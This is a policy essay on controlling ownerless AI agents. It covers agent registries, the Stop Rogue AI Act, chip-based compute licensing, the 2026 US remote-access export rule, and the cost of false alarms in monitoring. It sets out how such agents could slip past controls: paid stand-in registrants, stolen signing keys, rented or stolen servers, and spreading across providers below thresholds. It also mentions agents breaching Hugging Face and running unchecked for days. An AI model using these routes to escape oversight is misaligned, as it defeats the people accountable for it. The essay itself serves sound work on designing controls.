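Registers have long been used for control as well as information. In Hadfield's account, early states fixed people's surnames to tax them, and guild charters restricted who could practise a trade while passing some of the proceeds to the ruler. Professional registers let the state punish misconduct by withdrawing the right to practise. Her off-switch for AI agents also works by withdrawing registration, so its safety depends on who may do so, on what grounds, and how quickly the principal can appeal. Several competing registries would let a refused principal apply elsewhere, but they would also let a dishonest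 one choose the least careful registry.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

In September 2026, Congressmen Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill that sounds like compulsory registration. Gottheimer said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*.

The bill is much narrower. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office says in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that it directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, to produce guidance for organisations. The guidance would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, monitor agents in real time and cut off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have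 to build these safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents.

The standards would be voluntary for most other organisations, and NIST would have a year after enactment to write them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), reposted by Congressman Mike Lawler's office. An inventory under the bill is an organisation's list of the agents on its own network. The sponsors' description includes no national register and no duty on individuals. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that supports the bill, calls it the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", which is a more accurate name.

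The bill could still lead towards registration. Companies that sell to the government might use the same identifiers for their other customers, and private services might then expect them. The standards would determine whether that opened or closed the market. Infoblox, another supporter, says the bill promotes open standards built on the internet's existing domain name system, which any supplier could use.

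Accounts of the bill's status conflict. Gottheimer's office says that he and Lawler introduced it on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills announced but not formally introduced. The sponsors' announcement gives no bill number. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so unless this one passes in December, its supporters will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats, Gottheimer's party, majorities in both chambers of the new Congress. They will then control the House agenda, though Lau and colleagues consider the shape of their AI effort unclear.

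Other bills in Congress would not create a general register of agents either. The AI INSIGHT Act would help federal civilian agencies see, restrict and shut off the agents on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act comes closest to a national registry. It would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents, according to Warner's office (2026).

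### Refusing the unregistered

An ownerless agent has nobody to register it and, if it is avoiding attention, no reason to register itself. A registry therefore affects it only when services refuse unregistered agents. But the requests a website receives come from a computer and don't show whether a person is typing. An agent without an identifier can pose as a human visitor, so to keep such agents out, a site has to ask some or all of its human visitors to prove they are human.

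Suppose a site gets a million visits a day, half of them from people, and its detection software mistakes 1% of the people for agents. It then challenges 5,000 people a day. If 100 of the visits come from ownerless agents and the software catches 90, the site challenges about 56 people for every ownerless agent it stops. These figures are invented, but the imbalance will persist as long as ownerless agents are rare. But sites have other reasons to look for bots of all kinds, and many already do. Hadfield and colleagues cite a report by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

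Agents will also get better at imitating people, which will bring strict sites closer to checking everyone. Some credentials could prove that a visitor is a person without giving a name. This would reduce the loss of privacy, but people would still need a credential to use the site. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that identity systems create friction for people who have to prove they are not agents.

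They would vary the requirement with the stakes. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents could likewise face checks before they open accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. This is the most defensible form of the rule, because many of these transactions already require people to identify themselves, so refusing unregistered agents there would add little burden for humans. Ownerless agents could still browse, post, send email and look for software flaws.

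A rule limited to important transactions could nevertheless make it hard for an ownerless agent to pay its way. Write $E[R]$ for its expected revenue, $C$ for its total costs, and $s$ for the share of its revenue that comes from customers who begin to refuse unregistered agents. The agent can no longer cover its costs when

$$(1-s)\,E[R] < C, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad s > 1-\frac{C}{E[R]}$$

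An agent that earns 20% more than it spends fails once it loses just over a sixth of its revenue, while one that earns three times its costs survives until it has lost two thirds. Agents earned little in the trials of 2026, so for now they might fail even if only a minority of customers refused to deal with them.

The calculation assumes that the agent cannot replace the lost customers. Victims of fraud do not check registrations, so an agent that makes its money by fraud loses little. Hadfield and colleagues also expect agents shut out of ordinary finance to turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks. They suggest that developers train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly instructs them to use it. That would restrain an ordinary agent that drifted from its task, but someone who wanted to release an ownerless agent could train the refusal out of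 an open-weight model.

An agent could also register through a paid stand-in, as in Hu and Fangting's scenario. The registry would then lead investigators to a person with no control over the agent and perhaps no money. Company registers have the same weakness, because owners can hide behind paid directors. Registries could require insurance before recording high-risk permissions, which would make a penniless stand-in less useful but raise costs for everyone else.

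If ownerless agents could register, as Ball proposes, services would have more reason to suspect one that did not. But the agents that registered would probably be the least dangerous. Hadfield and colleagues also acknowledge that people could use legal personhood to escape liability by shifting it on to an agent. Proposals of this kind have already reached legislatures. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill from President Javier Milei for companies owned by humans and run by agents, and Delaware has a similar proposal. Neither would provide for ownerless agents, because the companies would still have human owners.

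### A stolen identifier

A thief who copies only the florist's identifier gains little, because signing the wholesaler's random number requires the private key. If the thief also steals that key, the wholesaler would see a registered agent with a valid signature, and the registry would name the florist as responsible for an order she knew nothing about. This kind of theft is realistic, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained credentials there.

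How long the thief can go on depends on three periods: the time $D$ until the florist discovers the theft and revokes the key, the interval $R$ at which wholesalers check for revoked keys, and the lifetime $T$ of a key before it expires. The thief has at most

$$\min(D+R,\; T)$$

OpenAI took eleven days to begin stopping its agents in July. If the florist took as long and wholesalers checked once a day, the thief would have up to twelve days. Keys that expired after a day would cut this to one day, unless the thief also controlled the machine that requests new keys.

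Checking more often reduces privacy. If every wholesaler asks the registry about the florist's agent at every order, the registry gets a detailed record of where she shops. Wholesalers could instead download a full list of revoked keys each hour and look up her agent privately, though they might then learn of a revocation up to an hour late. This seems a better default for ordinary purchases, with live checks for the few where an hour matters.

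The florist also needs a way to show that her own agent did not place the order. Tamper-proof logs, which Axios lists among the subjects of the proposed NIST standards, could help her do so. A registry entry should be treated as a reason to contact her, not as proof that she is liable. Otherwise, registration would expose careful principals to claims over what thieves did with their keys, while ownerless agents using stolen keys would remain unidentified.

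### An agent run at home

A hobbyist might run an open-weight model on her own computer as an agent that looks for second-hand bicycle parts, emails the sellers and sometimes buys something. She would be the agent's deployer, operator and principal at once, and no company would be responsible for it.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would not require her to do anything. Under the workshop design she could leave the agent unregistered, but a marketplace might accept only agents with full profiles. The profile is supposed to list the tests the model has undergone, and a model she has modified herself may have undergone none. A cautious marketplace could then refuse her agent and accept one from a large company, even though she would be as easy to hold responsible as a customer of that company.

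A mandatory registry could be less of a burden on the hobbyist if it required only disclosure. Hadfield's 2023 proposal for AI models would require developers to report what they know about a model but not to meet any standard. Under a similar rule for agents, the hobbyist might register for free in her own name, without a certificate or a paid provider. Even so, a registry that kept her name would hold more information about her than sellers need to trade with her. If only businesses had to check the registry, as Hadfield proposes for buyers of models, private sellers would not have to look up every agent that writes to them.

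It is less clear whether a registration rule should cover a hobbyist's agent that only sorts files on her own computer. Hadfield leaves a similar question open for companies that run downloaded models internally, and says the answer depends on the risks. Accountability in trade, at least, would be no reason to register the hobbyist's agent, since nobody else deals with it.

She could also log in to the marketplace under her own name and let the agent use the site. The marketplace might never notice, but a seller with a complaint could still find her through the account. An agent's use of its principal's account therefore already serves most of the purposes of a separate identifier. Registration adds most for agents that hold accounts or make contracts in their own right, and few hobbyists need such agents.

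## Licensing access to computing power

Licensing compute would reach unregistered agents, because they still have to run on somebody's chips. It would also affect everyone else who uses the same chips, such as a laboratory modelling proteins or a start-up building a translation tool.

### Why compute is a chokepoint

Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the vast majority of those chips, and a few companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design the hardware. Anthony Aguirre relies on these facts in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, his 2025 essay against building AI that matches or surpasses people across the board. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He writes that software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily, while AI hardware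 is expensive, very hard to make and easy to count. He compares large amounts of this hardware to enriched uranium.

Few companies make the chips, but data centres in many countries buy them and rent them to customers, some of whom resell what they rent. Aguirre says that checking compliance with a global limit would involve only a handful of large companies. That is plausible for a limit on very large clusters of chips, but an authority looking for one agent on one rented server would need the help of every company that rents out servers.

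### Where a licence can attach

Governments can license access to computing power as early as the sale of chips. In January 2026 the US government published conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and sales of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales for use in the United States. Regulators have few sellers to supervise at this stage, but a seller may not know what happens to the chips later.

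A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer uses and which account pays for them, so a licence or customer check by the provider could stop an ownerless agent from renting a server. It would do nothing about an agent running on stolen compute or on a machine that someone bought for it before disappearing.

A licence could also cover large training runs. Aguirre would require developers to report any model whose training takes more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP), and would ban training runs above $10^{27}$. Few organisations train on this scale, so the rule would burden few people. But an ownerless agent can copy an existing model instead of training one, so limits on training would affect it only by restricting the models that developers release in future.

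The last point is running a finished model, which an ownerless agent can't avoid. Aguirre would require reports above $10^{18}$ operations a second, which he equates with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and would start with a cap of $10^{20}$. These limits are far too high to affect a single agent, since he designed them to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In a footnote, he separately suggests that governments forbid systems that copy themselves and evolve.

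### Chips that need renewed permission

A licence on paper depends on people obeying it. Aguirre would back it with locks inside the chips, similar to those that let a phone's owner disable it after a theft. The process would have four steps:

1. The manufacturer seals a secret key inside each chip, which lets the chip prove its identity.
2. An authority that Aguirre calls the "governor", by default the company that sold the chip, sends a signed permit for a certain amount of computation or time.
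3. The chip checks the signature and counts down as it works.
4. When the permit runs out, the chip stops until a new one arrives.

The governor can then switch off a model by withholding the next permit. It can also check roughly where a chip is. If a station sends the chip a message and receives a signed reply after $t$ seconds, the chip's distance $d$ must satisfy

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply within a thousandth of a second puts the chip within about 150 kilometres, whatever its owner claims.

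Shorter permits let the governor stop chips sooner but make the system more vulnerable to failures. With hourly permits, a chip could run for up to an hour after the governor decided to stop it, and any failure at the governor that lasted longer than an hour would stop all the other chips too.

The permit, however, goes to a chip, not to an agent. If an agent rented a server, the cloud company would obtain the permits, and the agent could use the chips like any other customer. The governor could stop the agent only after someone had worked out which server it was using. Permits would therefore speed up takedowns but would not reveal where agents are running. They would also not work on older chips without the locks, although Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version.

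*Keep the Future Human* concedes that at the national level its scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", though it considers this much safer than a merger of governments with the companies that own the most powerful AI. It also suggests that a permit could need signatures from several governors. If a permit needs three signatures out of five, it takes three governors withholding theirs to switch a chip off, but if it needs all five, any one of them can.

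### The US rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States extended its export controls to the remote use of chips. Companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

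The rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. Data centres that pool their work count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work across linked sites.

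"Knows" has a wide meaning here. The exporter has to collect information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from the listed countries owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew, unless the exporter settles the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

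These duties continue after the sale. Chips already installed in a data centre can need a licence when their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres that were already serving the listed companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

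Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence. No licence is needed if the recipient has a US parent company, but the supplier must then report to BIS every month. A data centre that provides compute only for recommending products or content is exempt from the remote-access rule if the exporter reports the arrangement.

BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration had issued but the government never enforced. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. It exempted close allies and small purchases of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

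WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold notably low because it is less than half of that exemption, but the two figures measure different things. The exemption limited what any recipient could buy without a licence, while the new threshold counts only the compute that a data centre provides to companies from the listed countries. A data centre with no such customers could be very large without crossing it.

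### The dispute over legal authority

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the agency's powers to cloud services, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale concludes it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

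BIS responds that it still regulates chips. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer" of the chips within a foreign country, and the law already lets it license transfers. The argument is clever but strained, because the chips may not move or change hands.

Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now maintains that this requirement always applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a foreign data centre's compute, and advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "significant but contestable".

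The rulemaking process was also unusual. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing the rule. Commerce relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

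### Whether the rule could be turned on ownerless agents

The stated reason for the rule is the threat from China and other embargoed countries, not from rogue AI. BIS warns that those countries could use American chips for AI that supports weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its references to "super intelligence" don't suggest a concern with rogue AI, since an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with that phrase. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, likewise welcomed the rule for closing a loophole that China had exploited (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

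Some of these export controls would suit a rule on ownerless agents. Exporters already have to ask data centres who their customers are, and a data centre's refusal to answer counts against the exporter. WilmerHale notes that BIS can also tell individual companies that they need a licence for particular items. The threshold applies to the total compute that the listed companies receive from a data centre, so an operator with many small anonymous customers may already have to identify them to show that the total is below it.

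Other parts of the rule would need replacing. It identifies customers by the location of their headquarters, and an ownerless agent has none, so officials would have to write a new category for customers whom nobody can identify. As National Law Review points out, the rule also doesn't cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. It wouldn't apply if an ownerless agent rented a server in Ohio. Export law is poorly suited to closing that gap, and Congress would probably have to pass a separate law for domestic providers.

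The easier change would be to lower the threshold or widen the list of customers abroad. BIS's recent use of the words "for an entity" shows how far it can broaden an existing control without a new law. That doesn't mean it intends to regulate ownerless agents, but a later government could extend the customer checks that people now accept as a measure against China.

### How low the threshold would have to be

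TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. To find it, double the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers:

$$2 \times 989.5 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives just under 758, so a data centre would have to provide at least 758 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers, to cross the threshold. National Law Review gives the same figures.

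That is a sensible size for a rule about training. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 758 H100s do at most $7.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. At that speed they would take about five months to reach $10^{25}$ operations, where Aguirre's reporting duty begins. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at full speed.

Running a model takes much less, and depends first on memory. The chips have to hold all the weights, whose total size is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open-weight model when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte (8 bits) each, they take up about 671 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fits on two eight-chip servers, with room for the text it is working on.

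| Model | Size of weights | H100s for one copy | TPP | Copies that fit below the US threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model: 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | 1 | 15,832 | 757 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 GB | 16 | 253,312 | 47 |
| Hypothetical model with 5 terabytes of weights | 5,000 GB | 64 | 1,013,248 | 11 |

Some newer open-weight models are larger than DeepSeek-R1, but even with a model seven times its size, 11 copies would fit below the threshold. TPP also ignores memory, so it understates how many copies of a model some chips can run. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory, so a single server can hold DeepSeek-R1 and 94 copies would fit below the threshold.

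A rule that covered every copy of DeepSeek-R1 would therefore need a threshold at least 47 times lower. At the earlier price of $2 an hour per chip, a customer at the present threshold spends about $13 million a year, while someone running one copy on 16 H100s spends $32 an hour. University departments, small companies and some individuals rent compute on that scale. The rule would have to extend to gaming computers to cover the small model as well, because its 15 gigabytes of weights fit on a good graphics card.

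Agents are also easier to spread across providers than training runs are. The chips in a large training run need very fast connections, so they usually sit together and are easy to count as one cluster. Copies of an agent can run separately, for example on one server from each of 50 providers. A rule that adds up compute across linked data centres would miss them unless the providers also compared their customer lists.

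The authority might decide not to pursue small models because they are less capable. An agent that can barely earn money using a leading model will struggle more with one small enough for a gaming computer. That is a good reason to accept this gap for now, but the reason weakens as small models improve.

### The case for strict limits

Supporters of tight control over compute mostly worry about dangers worse than a self-funding agent. Dan Hendrycks, who worked on the agent-identifier design, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. States could limit who built nuclear weapons by securing uranium, and the three expect AI chips to play a similar role. They want governments to track where advanced chips are, stop smuggling, and use chip features such as built-in location checks.

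They use "rogue actors" to mean terrorist groups and small pariah states, and treat loss of control over AI as a separate threat. They support tracking chips because these groups and states can't make advanced chips and have to buy or steal them, and because even rival governments share an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. This is a better answer to the objection that countries would never cooperate than an argument about ownerless agents, because terrorism frightens governments that have shown little interest in rogue AI.

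The comparison with uranium works less well for running models than for training them. Making a bomb takes a lot of enriched uranium, which few people need for anything else. Running a finished model takes a server or two, and millions of people use chips for ordinary work. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want developers to protect their weights from theft and to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Neither measure helps much with open-weight models. That leaves chips as the main thing to control, even though running a model takes far fewer of them than training one.

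In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, proposed an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. MIRI fears that a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone. If that is right, one secret project anywhere could be fatal, so this is a much stronger case for near-complete coverage than the one based on ownerless agents.

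MIRI's cluster limit of 16 H100s is 47 times lower than the US threshold, but it is still enough to run one copy of DeepSeek-R1, according to the table. An ownerless agent could therefore run on a capable model under this treaty. The treaty's design is consistent with the aim of stopping superintelligence, but it would need a lower limit to stop every ownerless agent.

### Falling hardware needs

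Any threshold also ages. Keep the Future Human cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance on image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a model that takes 758 H100s to train today would need, after $t$ years,

$$n(t) = \frac{758}{2.5^{\,t}}$$

That is about 49 chips after three years and eight, or a single server, after five. The study is old and concerns a different kind of AI, so the dates are only illustrative. But if the trend is anywhere near that steep, regulators would have to cut the threshold by more than half each year to keep covering the same capability.

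Faster chips cause the opposite problem, because a fixed threshold covers purchases of fewer and fewer chips. National Law Review estimates that it takes 758 H100s to cross the US threshold but only 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Raising the threshold would spare those buyers but also let more capable training runs through. Aguirre acknowledges both effects, and expects a limit on computation to become harder to maintain, and perhaps irrelevant.

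He replies that a few years' delay is worthwhile. Defenders also gain from cheaper computation, and a bank whose security runs on a new model may have little to fear from an agent on a five-year-old one. This is a good argument for limiting the largest training runs, because such limits provide that delay with little burden on everyone else. It is a weaker argument for limits aimed at ownerless agents, because limits that would reach them would also affect small users.

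MIRI goes further and would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on training models with much less compute. That follows from its aims, since a limit on chips can't last if algorithms keep improving. But the agreement would then cover what researchers may study and publish as well as the hardware they use.

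## Monitoring online activity to find ownerless agents

A compute threshold high enough to exempt universities and small companies also exempts an agent that runs on two rented servers. To find that agent, somebody would have to notice its online activity, such as opening accounts or making payments.

Monitoring is pervasive when it covers nearly everyone's activity across many services, whether or not anyone suspects them. A company that logs its own agents monitors much more narrowly, because it records software it is already responsible for. A targeted investigation starts from evidence, such as a fraud complaint, and follows one account or a group of linked accounts. Some monitoring falls between these types.

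| Degree | Whose activity | What starts it | Could it find an ownerless agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging one's own agents | The operator's agents | Routine | No, though the logs may show how an agent escaped |
| Screening by one service | That service's users | Routine | Yes, if the agent behaves oddly there |
| Oversight by compute providers | Their large customers | The size of the purchase | Only if many copies share one provider |
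| Targeted investigation | One account or a linked group | A report or other evidence | Yes, once somebody has noticed it |
| Pervasive monitoring | Nearly everyone | Routine | Perhaps, after searching everyone else too |

The US government's bulk collection of phone records after 2001 belongs in the last row. Bank reporting of suspicious payments falls between the second row and the last, because each bank screens only its own customers but sends its reports to a central authority.

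### What companies can see of their own agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. The registration schemes also rely on one of these, agent identifiers.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them immediately. This suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a cap on usage. A monitor could also flag an agent that moves large sums or starts many sub-agents, and pause it until the user confirms. The monitor need not keep any record, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without storing the conversation.

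Investigators can use activity logs to find out what an agent did. The logs range from brief summaries to records of every input and output. Harm may be discovered long after an agent has stopped, so some logs would have to be kept that long. If somebody started a new agent with the old one's memory, an investigator would need the logs of both.

Chan and colleagues don't rank the three measures by intrusiveness, because each can be mild or severe. For example, an identifier could reveal only that the sender is an agent, or it could include the user's name and goals. They think the amount of data should rise with the risk of the activity, but they don't recommend that governments require any of the measures now.

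All three work best when a company runs the agent for its users, because the company already sees all the agent's inputs and outputs. An ownerless agent that paid for access to a commercial model might be visible in the same way, since its every request would go through the developer's servers, and the developer could cut it off. The hard case is an agent that runs an open-weight model on rented or stolen machines.

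For agents that no company runs as a service, Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and payment services refuse any agent without an identifier. They concede that an agent could pose as a person, perhaps with forged or stolen documents. They also suggest that compute providers question customers with very large deployments, but this would miss a single agent.

Chan and colleagues also warn that governments or the companies holding the records could abuse them. If agents run people's errands, records of the agents are nearly records of the people, and they are easier to collect because they pass through one company. A handful of cloud companies dominate the market, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Chan and colleagues would therefore give each party only the detail it needs, which might be totals, records without names or, if someone shows a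 compelling reason, records with names.

OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious traffic two weeks before the July break-in, which suggests that companies need to act on what they already collect before anyone collects more. But nobody holds such logs for an ownerless agent. Its traces may be scattered among dozens of services, each with little in its records that looks odd. This is the best practical reason for combining everyone's data. Chan and colleagues make a related point about price-fixing, which a monitor can detect only by looking at several agents together.

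### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for pervasive monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though his main example is a weapon. He asks what would have happened if people could have made an atomic bomb with just a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery.

The physicists who discovered this could not have kept it secret for long, because students would have worked it out. A government could not have removed all the glass and metal from circulation. Threats of punishment would have stopped most people, but not those willing to destroy a city out of hatred, despair or curiosity. Bostrom calls people who would act this way even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He thinks they plausibly number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.

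His general hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
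- People and states have diverse motives, and a few would accept their own ruin to cause destruction.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He thinks the hypothesis is an open question, but that it is unreasonable to be confident it is false.

If anyone could build a bomb from household materials, the only defence would be to catch people while they prepared. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to AI software. The software passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

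He also argues that waiting is risky, because a surveillance system would take years to build while a dangerous recipe could spread in days. A state might therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on. But he suggests that a careful project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

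Bostrom does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers, and his practical suggestions are much narrower, such as tracking key biology equipment and checking the backgrounds of some laboratory staff. A response to his draft, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, includes a warning that journalists could mistake the tag for a policy proposal.

### Whether ownerless agents fit his conditions

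Punishment cannot deter ownerless agents, just as it cannot deter the apocalyptic residual. But judging by the incidents of 2026, the destruction these agents can cause falls far below Bostrom's threshold of more than 1.2 billion deaths, or a loss of over $50 trillion a year for a decade. Bostrom doubts that the world would count as vulnerable even if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear bomb in a year.

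Another of Bostrom's categories fits better. In it, many actors each do a little damage that adds up to devastation. He imagines an invention, perhaps a clever use of cryptocurrency, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger, and says that only unprecedented surveillance might then contain them. A large population of agents that fund themselves through fraud would be somewhat similar. But Bostrom also notes that slow, cumulative harm usually doesn't require watching everyone, because authorities can act afterwards and tolerate a few offenders who slip through. That would change only if ownerless agents spread quickly and did a great deal of damage.

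The ingredients also differ, because glass and metal are everywhere, while agents depend on servers that somebody owns. Bostrom accepts that restricting materials works well against some threats. The freedom tag might catch a person releasing an agent, but it would not detect an agent already running in a data centre. A search for agents would have to cover computers and networks, where an agent's traffic mixes with everyone else's.

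Two replies question Bostrom's premises. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and warns against relying too heavily on stronger government to deal with extreme scenarios. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not guaranteed.

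The objection about motives is weak in the case of easy nuclear weapons, because a few hundred willing people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. For ownerless agents, the objection is weaker in one respect and stronger in another. People can release an agent without wanting to hurt anybody, so there may be far more potential releasers than people in Bostrom's residual. For the same reason, most of the agents they release would not be trying to destroy anything.

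Hanson's worry about government applies more strongly when the threat is smaller. Bostrom writes that once bombs had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A monitoring system for ownerless agents could produce the same ratio of innocent to guilty people even if no such disaster had happened.

### A million false alarms

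Suppose that a billion accounts include 10,000 that belong to ownerless agents. A detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.99 = 9{,}900 \text{ correct flags}$$

$$999{,}990{,}000 \times 0.001 = 999{,}990 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about one flag in a hundred is right, because ownerless agents are so rare, as in the earlier example of a website that challenges its visitors. In general, if a share $p$ of accounts belongs to ownerless agents, the detector catches a share $h$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

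$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}$$

Catching the last 1% of agents barely changes the result. Reducing the false alarms changes it a great deal.

| Accounts wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | About 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | About 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | About 1,000 | 91% |

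In theory, a second test with the same accuracy would move the system from the top row to the bottom one, keeping about 9,800 of the agents and only 1,000 of the false alarms. This works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably wrongly flag somebody who schedules hundreds of posts or lets her own agent use her account.

An error rate of 0.1% is already optimistic, because ownerless agents may behave exactly like ordinary ones and differ only in that nobody is responsible for them. The fleet at the Chinese map service puzzled Swarmchasers until Tencent, the host, checked and found that it had an owner. If lawful agents ran just 1% of the billion accounts, a detector that could not tell them from ownerless agents would flag 10 million lawful accounts, or a thousand for every ownerless agent.

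Checking a million flags by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 94 people working for a year, which a government could easily afford. But those reviewers would be looking into the affairs of a million people who had done nothing wrong, and each new scan could add more.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on what follows the flag. A puzzle that takes ten seconds to solve is a minor inconvenience, and websites already use them. Closing an account, freezing a payment or opening a police file does much more harm to someone wrongly flagged. A flag that is right one time in a hundred might justify asking for more evidence, but it would be a poor basis for any of those actions.

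### Proving that one is not an agent

Someone whose account is wrongly flagged as an ownerless agent has to show that a person is behind it, and the simplest proof is an identity document. Laws that make websites check their visitors' ages create a similar demand, and more than half of US states have passed them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes these laws in its *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (April 2026).

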